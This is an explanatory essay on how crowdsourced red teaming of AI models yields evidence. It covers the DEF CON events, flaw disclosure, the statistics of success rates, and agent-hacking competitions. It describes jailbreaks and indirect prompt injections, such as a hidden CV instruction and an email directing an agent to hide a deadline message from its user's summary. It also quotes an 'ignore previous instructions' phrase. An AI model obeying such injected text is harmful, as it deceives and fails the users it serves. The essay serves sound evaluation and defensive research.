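# How crowdsourced red teaming of AI models can produce reliable evidence

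## What crowdsourced red teaming is and what it produces

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to learn how it fails. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military used the term as early as the 1960s, when a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" represented the United States. People in computer security later adopted the term. Crowdsourced red teaming opens the work to many outside participants, such as volunteers, competitors or people paid to find flaws. Crowdsourced red teaming of AI models became widely known in August 2023, when thousands of visitors to the DEF CON security conference tried to get chatbots to misbehave. Alan Mislove, then a White House science official, called the exercise the first public event of its kind.

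*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and the researchers' own observation of three public events. It describes most exercises as having four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence so that developers can correct the system and test later ones. The analysis is difficult because a large public exercise can return thousands of transcripts in which a model did something wrong, and it is often unclear what they prove about the model.

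### How an attacker reaches a model through its input

A chat model is a program that continues text. It takes in the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's newest message as one string, then builds its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking a likely continuation at each step. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, which makes a refusal likely but doesn't guarantee one. Rewording a request changes the string, which changes the odds of each possible reply.

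The content of red teaming can be entirely harmless. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in autumn 2024, in which 457 people enrolled. One of the systems was a travel adviser, and the participants' task was to make it state false facts or plan nonsensical trips.

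A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. The same pilot included a mild example, a film and television assistant that was not supposed to reveal spoilers. A participant who got it to reveal an ending had jailbroken it. NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025) classifies a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the person typing.

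Prompt injection means inserting instructions into a model's input that make it act against the wishes of its user or its operator (the business that runs the application). It is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in outside data that the model reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's instruction as the same kind of text.

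Older software had a similar weakness, in that attackers could type database commands into a web form. Programmers eventually fixed this with query formats that stop a database from ever treating the input as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because nothing inside them separates data from instructions. Developers can train a model to give some text priority over other text, but this only lowers the odds of a successful attack. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists such training among its defences.

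OpenAI reserves "prompt injection" for cases where a third party misleads the model, while *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on a month-long public competition, also uses the term for attacks typed directly into the chat. The wider sense is more useful here, with "indirect prompt injection" as the term for hidden attacks. It overlaps with jailbreaking when the person typing is trying to get around the rules.

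Indirect injection matters most for AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them read mail, run code or make purchases. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark another email, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the agent does both and the user gets a summary that looks ordinary. A record of an attack on an agent therefore has to include what the agent did with its tools, because the reply alone may not show that the attack worked.

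### Four sources of crowd data

An attempt is one try at making one model fail at one task. A submission is an attempt that a participant puts forward for judgement. The judge, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether the attack succeeded.

At a live event, people attack models for a few hours or days, usually through an interface that the organisers built. After the NIST pilot, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a US government partner drew on the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. The participants attacked office software from four model owners and looked for bad outputs in six categories of risk. Each record from an event like this is a conversation with a particular application, filed under a category. The CAMLIS organisers also asked the participants whether the categories were useful, so the event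 also produced criticism of the test itself.

Online competitions run for longer and keep fuller logs. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan and reported by Dziemian and colleagues, each scenario set the user's innocent task, the place where the attacker could insert text and the harmful action to aim for. Participants saw the models under random false names. They could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise, and they asked for a verdict only when they were satisfied with the response. The log contains the scenario, model, attack text and response for each attempt, plus a verdict for each submission. This kind of data is valuable because it includes the attempts that nobody submitted. The organisers then removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario.

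A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report valid faults. OpenAI, for instance, rewards researchers who find new routes for prompt injection or potential data leaks. Bug bounties can overlap with competitions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week "bug bounty" on indirect prompt injection, sponsored by several AI companies. In a classic bug bounty, though, the record is a written report of what the finder did, what the system did and why it matters. The company then accepts or rejects the claim. Finders have little reason to write up the failed attempts that came first.

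Some collections consist of jailbreaks gathered from forums or games. A forum post typically includes the text of an attack and its author's claim that it worked, but may not identify the model or version. Games can provide better evidence because the operator controls the target. In Pangea's virtual escape room (2025), players used prompt injection to get past a series of security guardrails. A game of this kind can log every attempt and whether it succeeded. If the collector keeps only the successful attacks, however, the collection lacks the failed attempts, just as one gathered from a forum does.

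### Why companies ask outsiders

The usual reason for crowdsourcing red teaming is coverage. No company employs people who between them speak every language, know every trade and have every motive for misusing a chatbot. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says that many of the highest-risk failures depend on specialist knowledge, languages or regional context that no single internal team can fully replicate. In July 2026, the company announced that it was funding 18 university laboratories on six continents and building a network of outside specialists. Kennedy and colleagues add that an in-house team tends to work from the developer's own list of harms, which may differ from the one users would draw up. Their third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

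Recent studies report that automated red teaming, in which AI models do the attacking, finds more vulnerabilities than people do on standard benchmarks, and for less money. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) accepts this result but argues that people are still needed. A benchmark consists of harms that somebody chose beforehand, so a better attacker searches that set more thoroughly but doesn't look outside it. In a current open-weight model (one that anyone can download), Gaikwad found that prompts in other languages exposed harms that English benchmarks missed.

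That argument supports inviting people who differ from the developers, which is not the same as inviting a lot of people. A thousand English-speaking security enthusiasts may share most of the developers' blind spots, and they may all look for the same problems. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that crowdsourced teams, working under time limits, concentrated on harms that were easy to produce and could leave harder ones untested.

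The organisers' instructions also narrow the search. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found instructions ranging from a bare request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own subcategories. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 versions and had one AI attacker work from each, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both produced more successful attacks than those in between, and instructions that defined the harm explicitly produced fewer. Because the attacker was a model, the sizes of these effects may not carry over to human crowds, but the broader finding that instructions limit what an exercise can find seems to apply to people too.

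### Discovery, measurement and a public voice

Organisers invite crowds for at least three purposes. They may want to discover failures that nobody knew about, to measure how easily a model fails, or, for political reasons, to give the public a say in what counts as failure. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that the stated purpose of an exercise is often vague.

The goals of discovery and measurement conflict. When the goal is to find unknown failures, participants should be free to pursue anything odd, and the hundredth example of a familiar weakness adds almost nothing. Measurement requires counting every attempt equally, including the failures, and if participants choose their own direction, nobody can say what their results are a sample of. A discovery exercise can still support measurement indirectly, by providing material for a separate test. The Singapore challenge, for example,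 supplied data for building benchmarks, which can then be used to test every model on the same questions.

Giving the public a say is a different purpose, because its success depends on who took part and what happened to their objections. One organiser told Singh and colleagues that a public competition made sense because a broad range of people must continually define what safety is. Singh and colleagues are more wary. They point out that public events let people test systems companies have already built but give them no direct role in shaping those still in development, and they ask whether the public is something to protect or a resource to use. The purposes can also conflict in practice. The CAMLIS exercise picked participants from the top scorers of an earlier round, which is a sensible way to get strong attackers but a poor way to hear from ordinary users.

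### Four claims the data may have to support

People use crowd data to back four different claims, each of which needs more than the one before.

The most modest claim that crowdsourced red teaming can support is that a particular failure can happen. One successful attack is enough to show this, as long as the record identifies the model and preserves the input and the response, and the response was correctly judged to be a failure. The attacker's skill and the number of attempts don't affect this claim.

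Estimating how often attacks succeed requires a record of the unsuccessful attempts too, and an account of what the attempts represent. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by a stated total, which can be attempts, submissions or sessions. Fifty successes are 10% of 500 attempts but 0.1% of 50,000. Even with the right total, the rate is only an estimate of an underlying quantity, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). They define that quantity by three choices: what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers make and how often, and the conditions under which attackers work, such as their resources and information. In an open competition, the participants decide much of this themselves.

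The claim that *model A is weaker than model B* requires two rates that estimate the same kind of quantity, each measured properly. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. They illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical example. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one can't show that the new drug is better, and a larger trial would not fix this. Comparing a model that experts attacked for a week with one that beginners attacked for an hour has the same flaw.

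The hardest claim to support is that *no serious failure remains*. Successful attacks can't support it, so the evidence has to come from searches that found nothing but would probably have found a serious failure if there were one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a harm occurs once in every 100 tries on average. The chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent tries is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%, so a clean result is strong evidence against a harm that common. If the harm occurs once in 100,000 tries, the chance of a clean result is about 99%, so a clean result is almost no evidence against it.

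Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a given testing budget can prove. For common harms, a benchmark of modest size is enough, and finding no failures can be stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. For rare, catastrophic harms, the eight sets of tests that Kaur audited were too small by several orders of magnitude. The calculation also assumes that attempts are roughly independent, so it overstates the evidence from a crowd whose members borrow each other's ideas and concentrate on easy targets. Attempts at one kind of harm, however many, are no evidence about another kind that nobody tried.

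## Single failures and systematic flaws

A single bad output proves that a failure can happen, but not that the model has a flaw, meaning behaviour that departs systematically from the model's stated purpose and limits. Training makes failures rare but doesn't rule them out, so even a model that works as its developer described can be expected to produce an occasional bad output.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use a spam filter to illustrate the difference between single failures and systematic flaws. Users expect some junk to get through. If somebody reports a missed email, the developer can add it to the training data but can do little else with the report. Even thousands of missed emails may not call for a change to the filter. A report that describes an easy way to get past the filter is far more useful, because fixing that flaw may take more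 than a few new training examples.

Computer security has traditionally dealt with vulnerabilities, weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to do damage. With ordinary software, one working demonstration is usually enough to show that a weakness exists. This concept fits language models poorly. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) point out in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that a leading model could refuse 99% of the prompts that would otherwise draw a toxic reply and still produce billions of toxic replies. If every prompt that drew one counted as a vulnerability, a company required to disclose vulnerabilities might have to report billions of them, even if they all had the same cause.

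The notion also leaves out harm that involves no attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites two incidents in which lawyers submitted court filings containing case law that a chatbot had made up. The lawyers were not attacking the chatbot, but the false information harmed them, their clients and the courts.

### Why a flaw depends on the model card

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design. The intent is what the model is for, preferably with figures for how well it should perform. The scope is the boundary of its intended operation, including known problems the developer does not plan to fix. Both belong in the model card, the developer's document describing the model's purpose, performance and limitations.

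The same output can be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another, depending on how the developer describes the model. If a company describes its image generator as safe for children, a pattern of violent pictures contradicts that description. If a developer releases a language model with a warning that it has no protections, a successful prompt injection is consistent with the warning. Cattell and colleagues accept that developers consider some failures intolerable even if they happen once, while other problems become visible only across an enormous number of outputs. They offer no formula for telling the two kinds apart and expect people to decide case by case.

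An obvious weakness of this definition is that it favours developers who say little about their models. McGregor, Anoke and Judd argue that, taken literally, it means language models can't have flaws, because their cards list properties and benchmark scores without saying what the models are for. Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause to cover unplanned uses. Once a set share of users had adopted a model for some purpose, that purpose would count as part of the card, even if the developer had never mentioned it.

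*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which a flaw can violate an "explicit or implicit policy" about safety, security or other undesirable effects. A developer therefore can't avoid the definition by leaving its policies unstated. However, the developer and the person reporting the flaw may first have to argue about what the implicit policy is.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

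In software security, the finder of a vulnerability usually tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing. If the company denies the problem exists, the finder's main recourse is to go public and argue for it. Cattell and colleagues adapted this process to AI under the name coordinated flaw disclosure, and their changes mostly concern evidence.

The person reporting a flaw submits a set of inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that these outputs violate the card. The developer checks that the examples support the argument and then decides whether the behaviour is in scope and contrary to what the model is intended to do. At this stage the developer can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds. The person who reported the flaw can appeal a rejection to an independent panel.

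The panel is there because either side can mislead the other. The finder may have collected only the outputs that look bad, and the developer may use data that nobody outside the company can see to insist that the system is within its normal error rate. Under the proposal, the panel could inspect that data confidentially. The developer would also keep the examples from every accepted report and rerun them on later versions, since a problem can return after a fix.

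A panel probably couldn't settle every dispute. Cattell and colleagues themselves say that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a report of bias is legitimate or a product of biased sampling. AI Village, the community of hackers and data scientists that tried the process at DEF CON in 2024, expected some cases to be undecidable and reviews to take longer than for software bugs.

### What four failures in 20 prompts can prove

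Suppose a developer states in a model card that its model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions. A participant presents 20 toxic questions, four of which the model answered. The failure rate is 20%, but the developer promised at most 5%.

If the true failure rate is 5% and the questions are independent, the chance of exactly *k* failures is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 20, multiplied by 0.05 to the power *k* and by 0.95 to the power 20 − *k*. This gives 35.8% for no failures, 37.7% for one, 18.9% for two and 6.0% for three. These add up to 98.4%, leaving about 1.6% for four or more. So either the developer's figure is wrong for questions like these or something fairly unlikely has happened.

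This reasoning works only if the participant chose the 20 questions before seeing the answers. Suppose she asked 200 and picked 20 to show the judges. A model that fails 5% of the time will fail on about 10 questions out of 200, and it has about a 99% chance of failing on at least four. She could combine four of the failures with 16 refusals, or present 10 failures and no refusals. Neither selection would be evidence against the developer's figure. Anyone judging her claim would need the other 180 results.

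A crowd can produce the same distortion even if no one selects which of their own results to report. Suppose 500 people each ask 20 fairly chosen questions of a model whose failure rate is exactly as promised. About eight will see four or more failures. If only those eight write reports, the judges will receive eight honest reports of a flaw that doesn't exist. The judges can guard against this by logging everyone's attempts, or by asking for the test to be repeated on new questions.

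Twenty questions are also too few to find a real flaw reliably. If the model refused only 80% of toxic questions, a participant who asked 20 would see four or more failures just 59% of the time. With 100 questions, a similarly strict threshold is 11 failures. A model that refused 80% would reach it more than 99% of the time, while one that refused 95% would reach it only about 1% of the time.

### The 2023 event: 21 tasks and eight models

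AI Village has announced three Generative Red Team events, which show organisers gradually adopting this way of thinking. It ran the first at DEF CON in August 2023 with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. The eight models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

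The format was capture the flag, a type of security contest in which players choose challenges from a board and score points for each one they complete. One of the 21 challenges was to extract a credit card number hidden in the model's instructions. In others, participants had to get the model to produce a wrong calculation, a made-up US law, an apology for human rights violations or a claim to be human. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that participants had 50 minutes, which is under two and a half minutes per challenge for anyone who tried them all. JD Supra describes people waiting an hour or more for a seat, and some queuing again for further turns.

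According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models at the event. They submitted 6,384 of these, and the judges accepted 2,702 (42.3% of submissions, or 15.5% of conversations).

The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%. That would be correct for a total of about 5,950 submissions, so the organisers may have excluded some 430, perhaps because nobody had graded them. This is a guess, since the definitions at the back of the slides don't explain the difference. The slides also give an average of 3.82 conversations per user, but the totals work out at 7.8. ITPro Today mistakenly reported the 2,702 accepted submissions as the total number of submissions.

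Participants chose their own challenges, and some challenges were much more popular than others. The credit card challenge attracted 2,350 conversations, while the "overcorrection" challenge, in which participants had to get the model to treat a majority and a minority group inconsistently, attracted 191. The table shows some of these counts, taken from the slides, and the share of submissions that judges accepted, as ITPro Today reported it.

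| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hidden credit card number | 2,350 | more than half |
| Wrong mathematics | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented geography | 1,069 | 61% |
| Calling one group less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
| Invented or misstated law | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrection | 191 | 40% |

These percentages don't measure how often the models failed, because participants submitted a conversation when they believed they had succeeded, and each conversation gave them several chances, with an average of 9.4 messages. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* recommends that later organisers limit the number of turns in the easier challenges. A participant with 12 turns can keep pressing the same model until it fails, whereas 12 single-turn attempts would push people to try different approaches.

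The organisers also could not attribute the failures to particular models. The companies had agreed to take part on condition that the models were anonymous, so the published conversations did not identify the vendor. The models also differed so much in kind that an average across all eight does not describe any system that someone could use or fix. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints parts of the organisers' final report, explains that some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a whole system with additional safety layers.

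The conversations did reveal some broad patterns. Well-known tricks rarely worked, and telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 tries. Questions that contained a false assumption worked much better. When one participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, the chatbot accepted the premise and elaborated on it. A tendency to accept false premises is closer to a systematic flaw than any single wrong answer is. But to show that a particular model has this flaw, someone would have to test it on a representative sample of false premises and compare the results with its developer's claims.

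In *Generative Red Team 3*, AI Village's announcement of the third event, the organisers later wrote that the 2023 format had not uncovered unknown flaws or produced insights for improving the models. The design made that likely, because nearly all the challenges named the failure in advance, and one asked participants to reproduce a known prompt injection. Another challenge, which drew 678 conversations, asked for techniques that weren't on the organisers' handout, but a participant could complete it by getting a single harmful reply.

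### The 2024 event: reports against a model card

For the second event, in August 2024, AI Village replaced the eight anonymous models with a named one, OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. It was paired with WildGuard, a model that screened for harmful requests and replies. The organisers wrote a model card for the pair and asked participants to prove it wrong. McGregor and colleagues, who include members of the judging panel, say the card's claims were intentionally unachievable. The organisers opened the event by telling the hackers they would find no flaws.

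Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports. A flaw report is a written argument, with data, that a model has a flaw, and the panel treated each one as a small piece of scientific work in need of peer review. The judges assessed reports on three criteria, which AI Village's *Rubric* sets out in full:

- **Significance** concerned whether the report showed a violation of the card serious enough to require a change to the card or the model.
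- **Evidence** concerned how the participant had chosen the prompts, what they had done to them and how many there were.
- **Consistency** concerned how the results compared with published tests of the model. The judges preferred reports on behaviour that no published test covered, and they demanded stronger proof from anyone who contradicted an existing result.

The panel reviewed the reports in stages, starting with quick checks, and fully reviewed only those that passed. It returned most reports to the participants at the first stage, most often because they had demonstrated a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic.

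The event's software addressed the problem of the missing 180 questions by recording every prompt and output, so participants couldn't hide unsuccessful attempts made on the event's system. When the judges spot-checked the logs, they found several reports whose arguments did not match the data. Dreadnode, which supplied the main interface, lists a published dataset from the event with about 121,000 rows. The logs don't include attempts made elsewhere, however, and because OLMo is open, participants could in principle have rehearsed on private copies.

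On the first day, many hackers submitted single prompts that had produced something harmful, which would have earned them a reward in ordinary security work. The judges would not pay for these as flaws, and participants became frustrated. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced new rules for the second day. The reward for showing that the card needed changing rose tenfold to $500, and a new $50 tier rewarded individual prompts that violated the card. The judges reviewed all the reports again under the new rules and paid more than 20 of the $50 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. They then closed that tier to jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them, though a jailbreak could still earn $500 if it revealed a general weakness.

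The notes justify the change with a calculation. If a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a person needs only 100 guesses on average to find a failure. Finding one is therefore almost no evidence that the system is worse than its developer claims.

Dustin Farley, who was attending his first DEF CON, describes the effect on his own work in *Generative Red Team 2 Review*. The judges returned an early report and asked him to quote the part of the card he was disputing and compare its stated failure rate with the one he had observed. He wrote 20 prompts of one type and ran each of them 25 times. When the judges wanted more, he added further prompts, including some that worked poorly and some that didn't work at all, and they accepted the report. The card, which had given only the nominal 90% refusal rate for malicious requests, now stated that the rate could drop to between 66% and 72% when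 a user disrupted the text with random characters.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single report. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls that he also began with a jailbreak, which earned him a small bounty. After talking to an organiser, he concluded that he should attack the model card more than the model. He noticed that the card presented OLMo as suitable for a broad range of uses and didn't mention legal advice.

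He first tested whether OLMo would agree with common misunderstandings of the law. It often did, but he had to read every reply closely to be sure. He then asked it for help with laws he had made up, so that any reply summarising one had to be false. Eight such prompts succeeded with high probability, and he sent in a report with statistics for each. The judges asked for 20 different prompts, so he wrote 12 more. The Allen Institute changed the card to warn that the model might give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

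Farley's and Shea-Blymyer's reports both fit the definition of a flaw better than anything a participant could have submitted in 2023, but they are weaker evidence about OLMo than the prizes might suggest. Shea-Blymyer had found a gap in the event's card that the Allen Institute had already addressed, by disclaiming legal advice in other documentation that participants never saw. The judges also discovered that the connection between WildGuard and OLMo was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system told OLMo to refuse and let it try again, whereas a stricter setup would have blocked the reply. This made jailbreaks easier, and the refusal rates measured at the event are specific to that setup.

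McGregor and colleagues nevertheless report that participants found a collection of jailbreaks that the developers' safety programme had not accounted for. They put the total payout at $7,400 from a pool of $10,000, while DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack* (2025) gives it as $7,850, shared among 48 people.

### The 2025 event: attacking the evaluations

A flaw report compares a model's behaviour with the figures in its card. Those figures come from evaluations, which are sets of test inputs with code to check the outputs. In 2024 the organisers assumed the evaluations were accurate. Afterwards they thought a faulty evaluation could give false assurance about a model, and they planned the third event around this problem. It was to feature several models built for different tasks, each with its own card. Participants would earn bounties for proving that the evaluations behind the cards were incomplete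 or wrong.

The 2024 rubric already gave examples of what they might look for. HarmBench, one of the tests behind OLMo's card, had a cybercrime category that covered only hacking, malware and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, so a good score there is no evidence about other kinds of cybercrime. The copyright category consisted mainly of requests for the lyrics of a named song. AI Village suggested that a better test would supply the first two verses and check whether the model continued them correctly, since a model might refuse the direct request and still reproduce the song.

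An evaluation can also be accurate on average but misleading for some of the people it covers. Shea-Blymyer asks what should happen if a model refuses 95% of toxic questions overall but only 90% of those about left-handed people. Both figures can be true, so the second doesn't refute the first. Whether the second figure belongs in the card depends on how much detail users need. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* had encouraged people to look for such differences, and for groups that the existing tests left out, such as the Māori.

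It is unclear whether the third event took place. AI Village advertised it for DEF CON in August 2025. The event's page still carries a notice that it will run online "in about a month", and AI Village's overview of the programme links to the announcement but not to any results. At DEF CON in August 2026, AI Village gave its main research track to 34 posters on the security of AI agents. Its *Events* page lists demonstrations and a capture-the-flag contest but no Generative Red Team. The proposal to pay a crowd to find errors in evaluations is a natural next step from the 2024 event, but there is no public evidence yet on whether it works.

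### Are public events worthwhile?

Feffer and colleagues examined six cases of red teaming, including the 2023 event, and raised the charge of "security theater", meaning precautions that look reassuring but do little to protect anyone. They aimed it at the way companies and governments talk about red teaming. They think red teaming can be useful, but that people who present it as a remedy for every risk are mostly calming regulators. The 2023 event is open to this criticism because it had White House support and a great deal of publicity, yet regulators could not learn anything about a specific model from its results.

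A blunter criticism came from DEF CON itself, whose *Almanack* for 2024 has a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Axios covered it in *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). The chapter's main contributor was Sven Cattell, who had helped to organise the first two events and was the lead author of the proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure. He wrote that public red teaming of an AI model was impossible, because developers don't properly document what their models are supposed to do and rely on inadequate evaluations.

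Cattell complained about missing standards, but he still saw a role for the public. He wanted companies to run permanent disclosure programmes with bounties, as they do for software. He also said that participants in 2024 had written better evaluations on security topics than the existing ones. When AI Village announced the third event, it argued that many people working together creatively can find more problems than a few experts.

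Defenders of public events often cite other benefits, such as wider participation and public education. The organisers of the 2023 event argued in their final report that when companies test behind closed doors, the people who make a model also decide what counts as a problem with it. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, told ITPro Today that public exercises bring in a wider range of perspectives than a professional red team. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* criticised red teaming as too narrow a frame for testing AI but praised the 2023 contest as a way to educate the public.

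Some evidence for the educational benefit comes from attendance records and one success story. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states in 2023. According to the *Almanack*, the top earner in 2024 had never heard of model evaluations before the event and within two days was producing reports that changed a model card. However, nobody seems to have measured what the other participants learned.

The claim about inclusion is harder to support, because people at a hacking conference are not a cross-section of the public. McGregor and colleagues suspect that they could judge all 200 reports partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. Most participants tried to get past the safety filter. A more varied crowd would have raised questions about medicine, law or local culture that the panel might not have had the expertise to answer.

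Demanding better evidence can also narrow participation. In 2023 anyone with 50 minutes could contribute. In 2024 a $500 report took hours of work, repeated discussions with the judges and, in practice, some programming. On the second day the organisers also required submissions in English, because the judges had struggled to grade replies in Japanese and Korean. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the new emphasis on rigour a step in the right direction. That was true for the quality of the evidence, but an English-only rule excludes some of the failures that outsiders are best placed to find.

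A permanent reporting system would give people more time than a weekend event in Las Vegas, and several groups have been working towards one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming (2025)* recommends standard flaw reports and coordination centres that would forward each report to every organisation it affects. Longpre and colleagues have built an open-source form for such reports, after consulting 49 experts and comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The systems differed widely in which reports they accepted and what information they collected. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form used by MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues security threats, had 53. Many of the AI researchers Longpre's team spoke to didn't know that such reporting channels existed.

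## Success rates when participants choose their targets

Competitions usually compare models with each other, unlike flaw reports, which concern one model at a time. The organisers let a crowd attack a dozen or more models, divide the number of successful attacks on each by the number of attempts, and publish a ranking. Readers tend to treat it as a ranking of how secure the models are. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, comes close to this view. It reports that models "differed sharply" in how many successful attacks participants found, and suggests that such comparisons can help people decide which model to adopt.

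An attack success rate depends on the people who attacked the model as well as on the model itself. In an open competition, the organisers pick the models, but the participants decide which ones to attack, how hard to try and when to stop. The rate can therefore change while the model stays the same. It also varies with the denominator the analyst uses, who attacked which model, and how many of the attempts came from the same few people. Gray Swan has run two very large competitions of this kind, and the published results are detailed enough to check how much each of these factors matters.

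### Spring 2025: 22 models and 1.8 million attempts

Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, and other sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. About 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and they shared $171,800 in prizes.

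Each scenario gave the model a job, a set of rules and some simulated tools, and the participant had to make it break a particular rule. In one, the model was a medical clerk that was not allowed to open other patients' records. In another, it sold insulin and was not allowed to charge more than $35 a vial. Participants typed some attacks straight into the chat and hid others in data that the model would read. The models had code names. New scenarios arrived in four weekly waves. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and a participant who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model and then to staff at the UK institute.

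Every model failed in every scenario at least once, so Gray Swan (2025) ranked the models by successes divided by attempts. These are some of the results:

| Model | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
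| Pixtral Large | 65,599 | 4,084 | 6.23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

Over all 22 models, the rate was 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 attempts, or 3.5%.

Participants made about twice as many attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as on Llama 3.1 405B, possibly because of the prize rules. The main leaderboard counted "unique breaks", and the top five people tied at 924, so speed decided their order. There were 968 possible combinations of the 22 models and 44 scenarios, and 924 is 21 times 44. A unique break was therefore probably one model beaten in one scenario, and the leaders had probably beaten every combination they could. If repeat successes on the same combination didn't count, participants had reason to leave the easy combinations after one success and spend the rest of the month on the hard ones.

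Stopping at the first success in each scenario lowers the success rate by a lot. Suppose a model is tested in two scenarios, and attacks succeed 50% of the time in one and 1% of the time in the other. Someone who makes the same number of attempts on both will succeed 25.5% of the time on average. Against the same model, someone who stops at the first success in each will need an average of two attempts on the easy scenario and 100 on the hard one. That is two successes in 102 attempts, or just under 2%.

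### March 2026: indirect prompt injection only

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published results from a smaller, more tightly designed competition. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models from nine developers. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools such as email or shopping sites, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one piece of outside data, could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

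After the organisers removed exact copies, the log contained 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To stop participants from picking models by reputation, the organisers showed each participant a different set of random false names for the models. The interface listed the names alphabetically and started on the first, so the default model was effectively random across participants.

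Judging had up to two steps. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. An AI model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, always including whether it hid the attack from the user, and the reply had to pass all of them. The organisers used both steps in 32 scenarios, only the program in seven and only the AI model in two.

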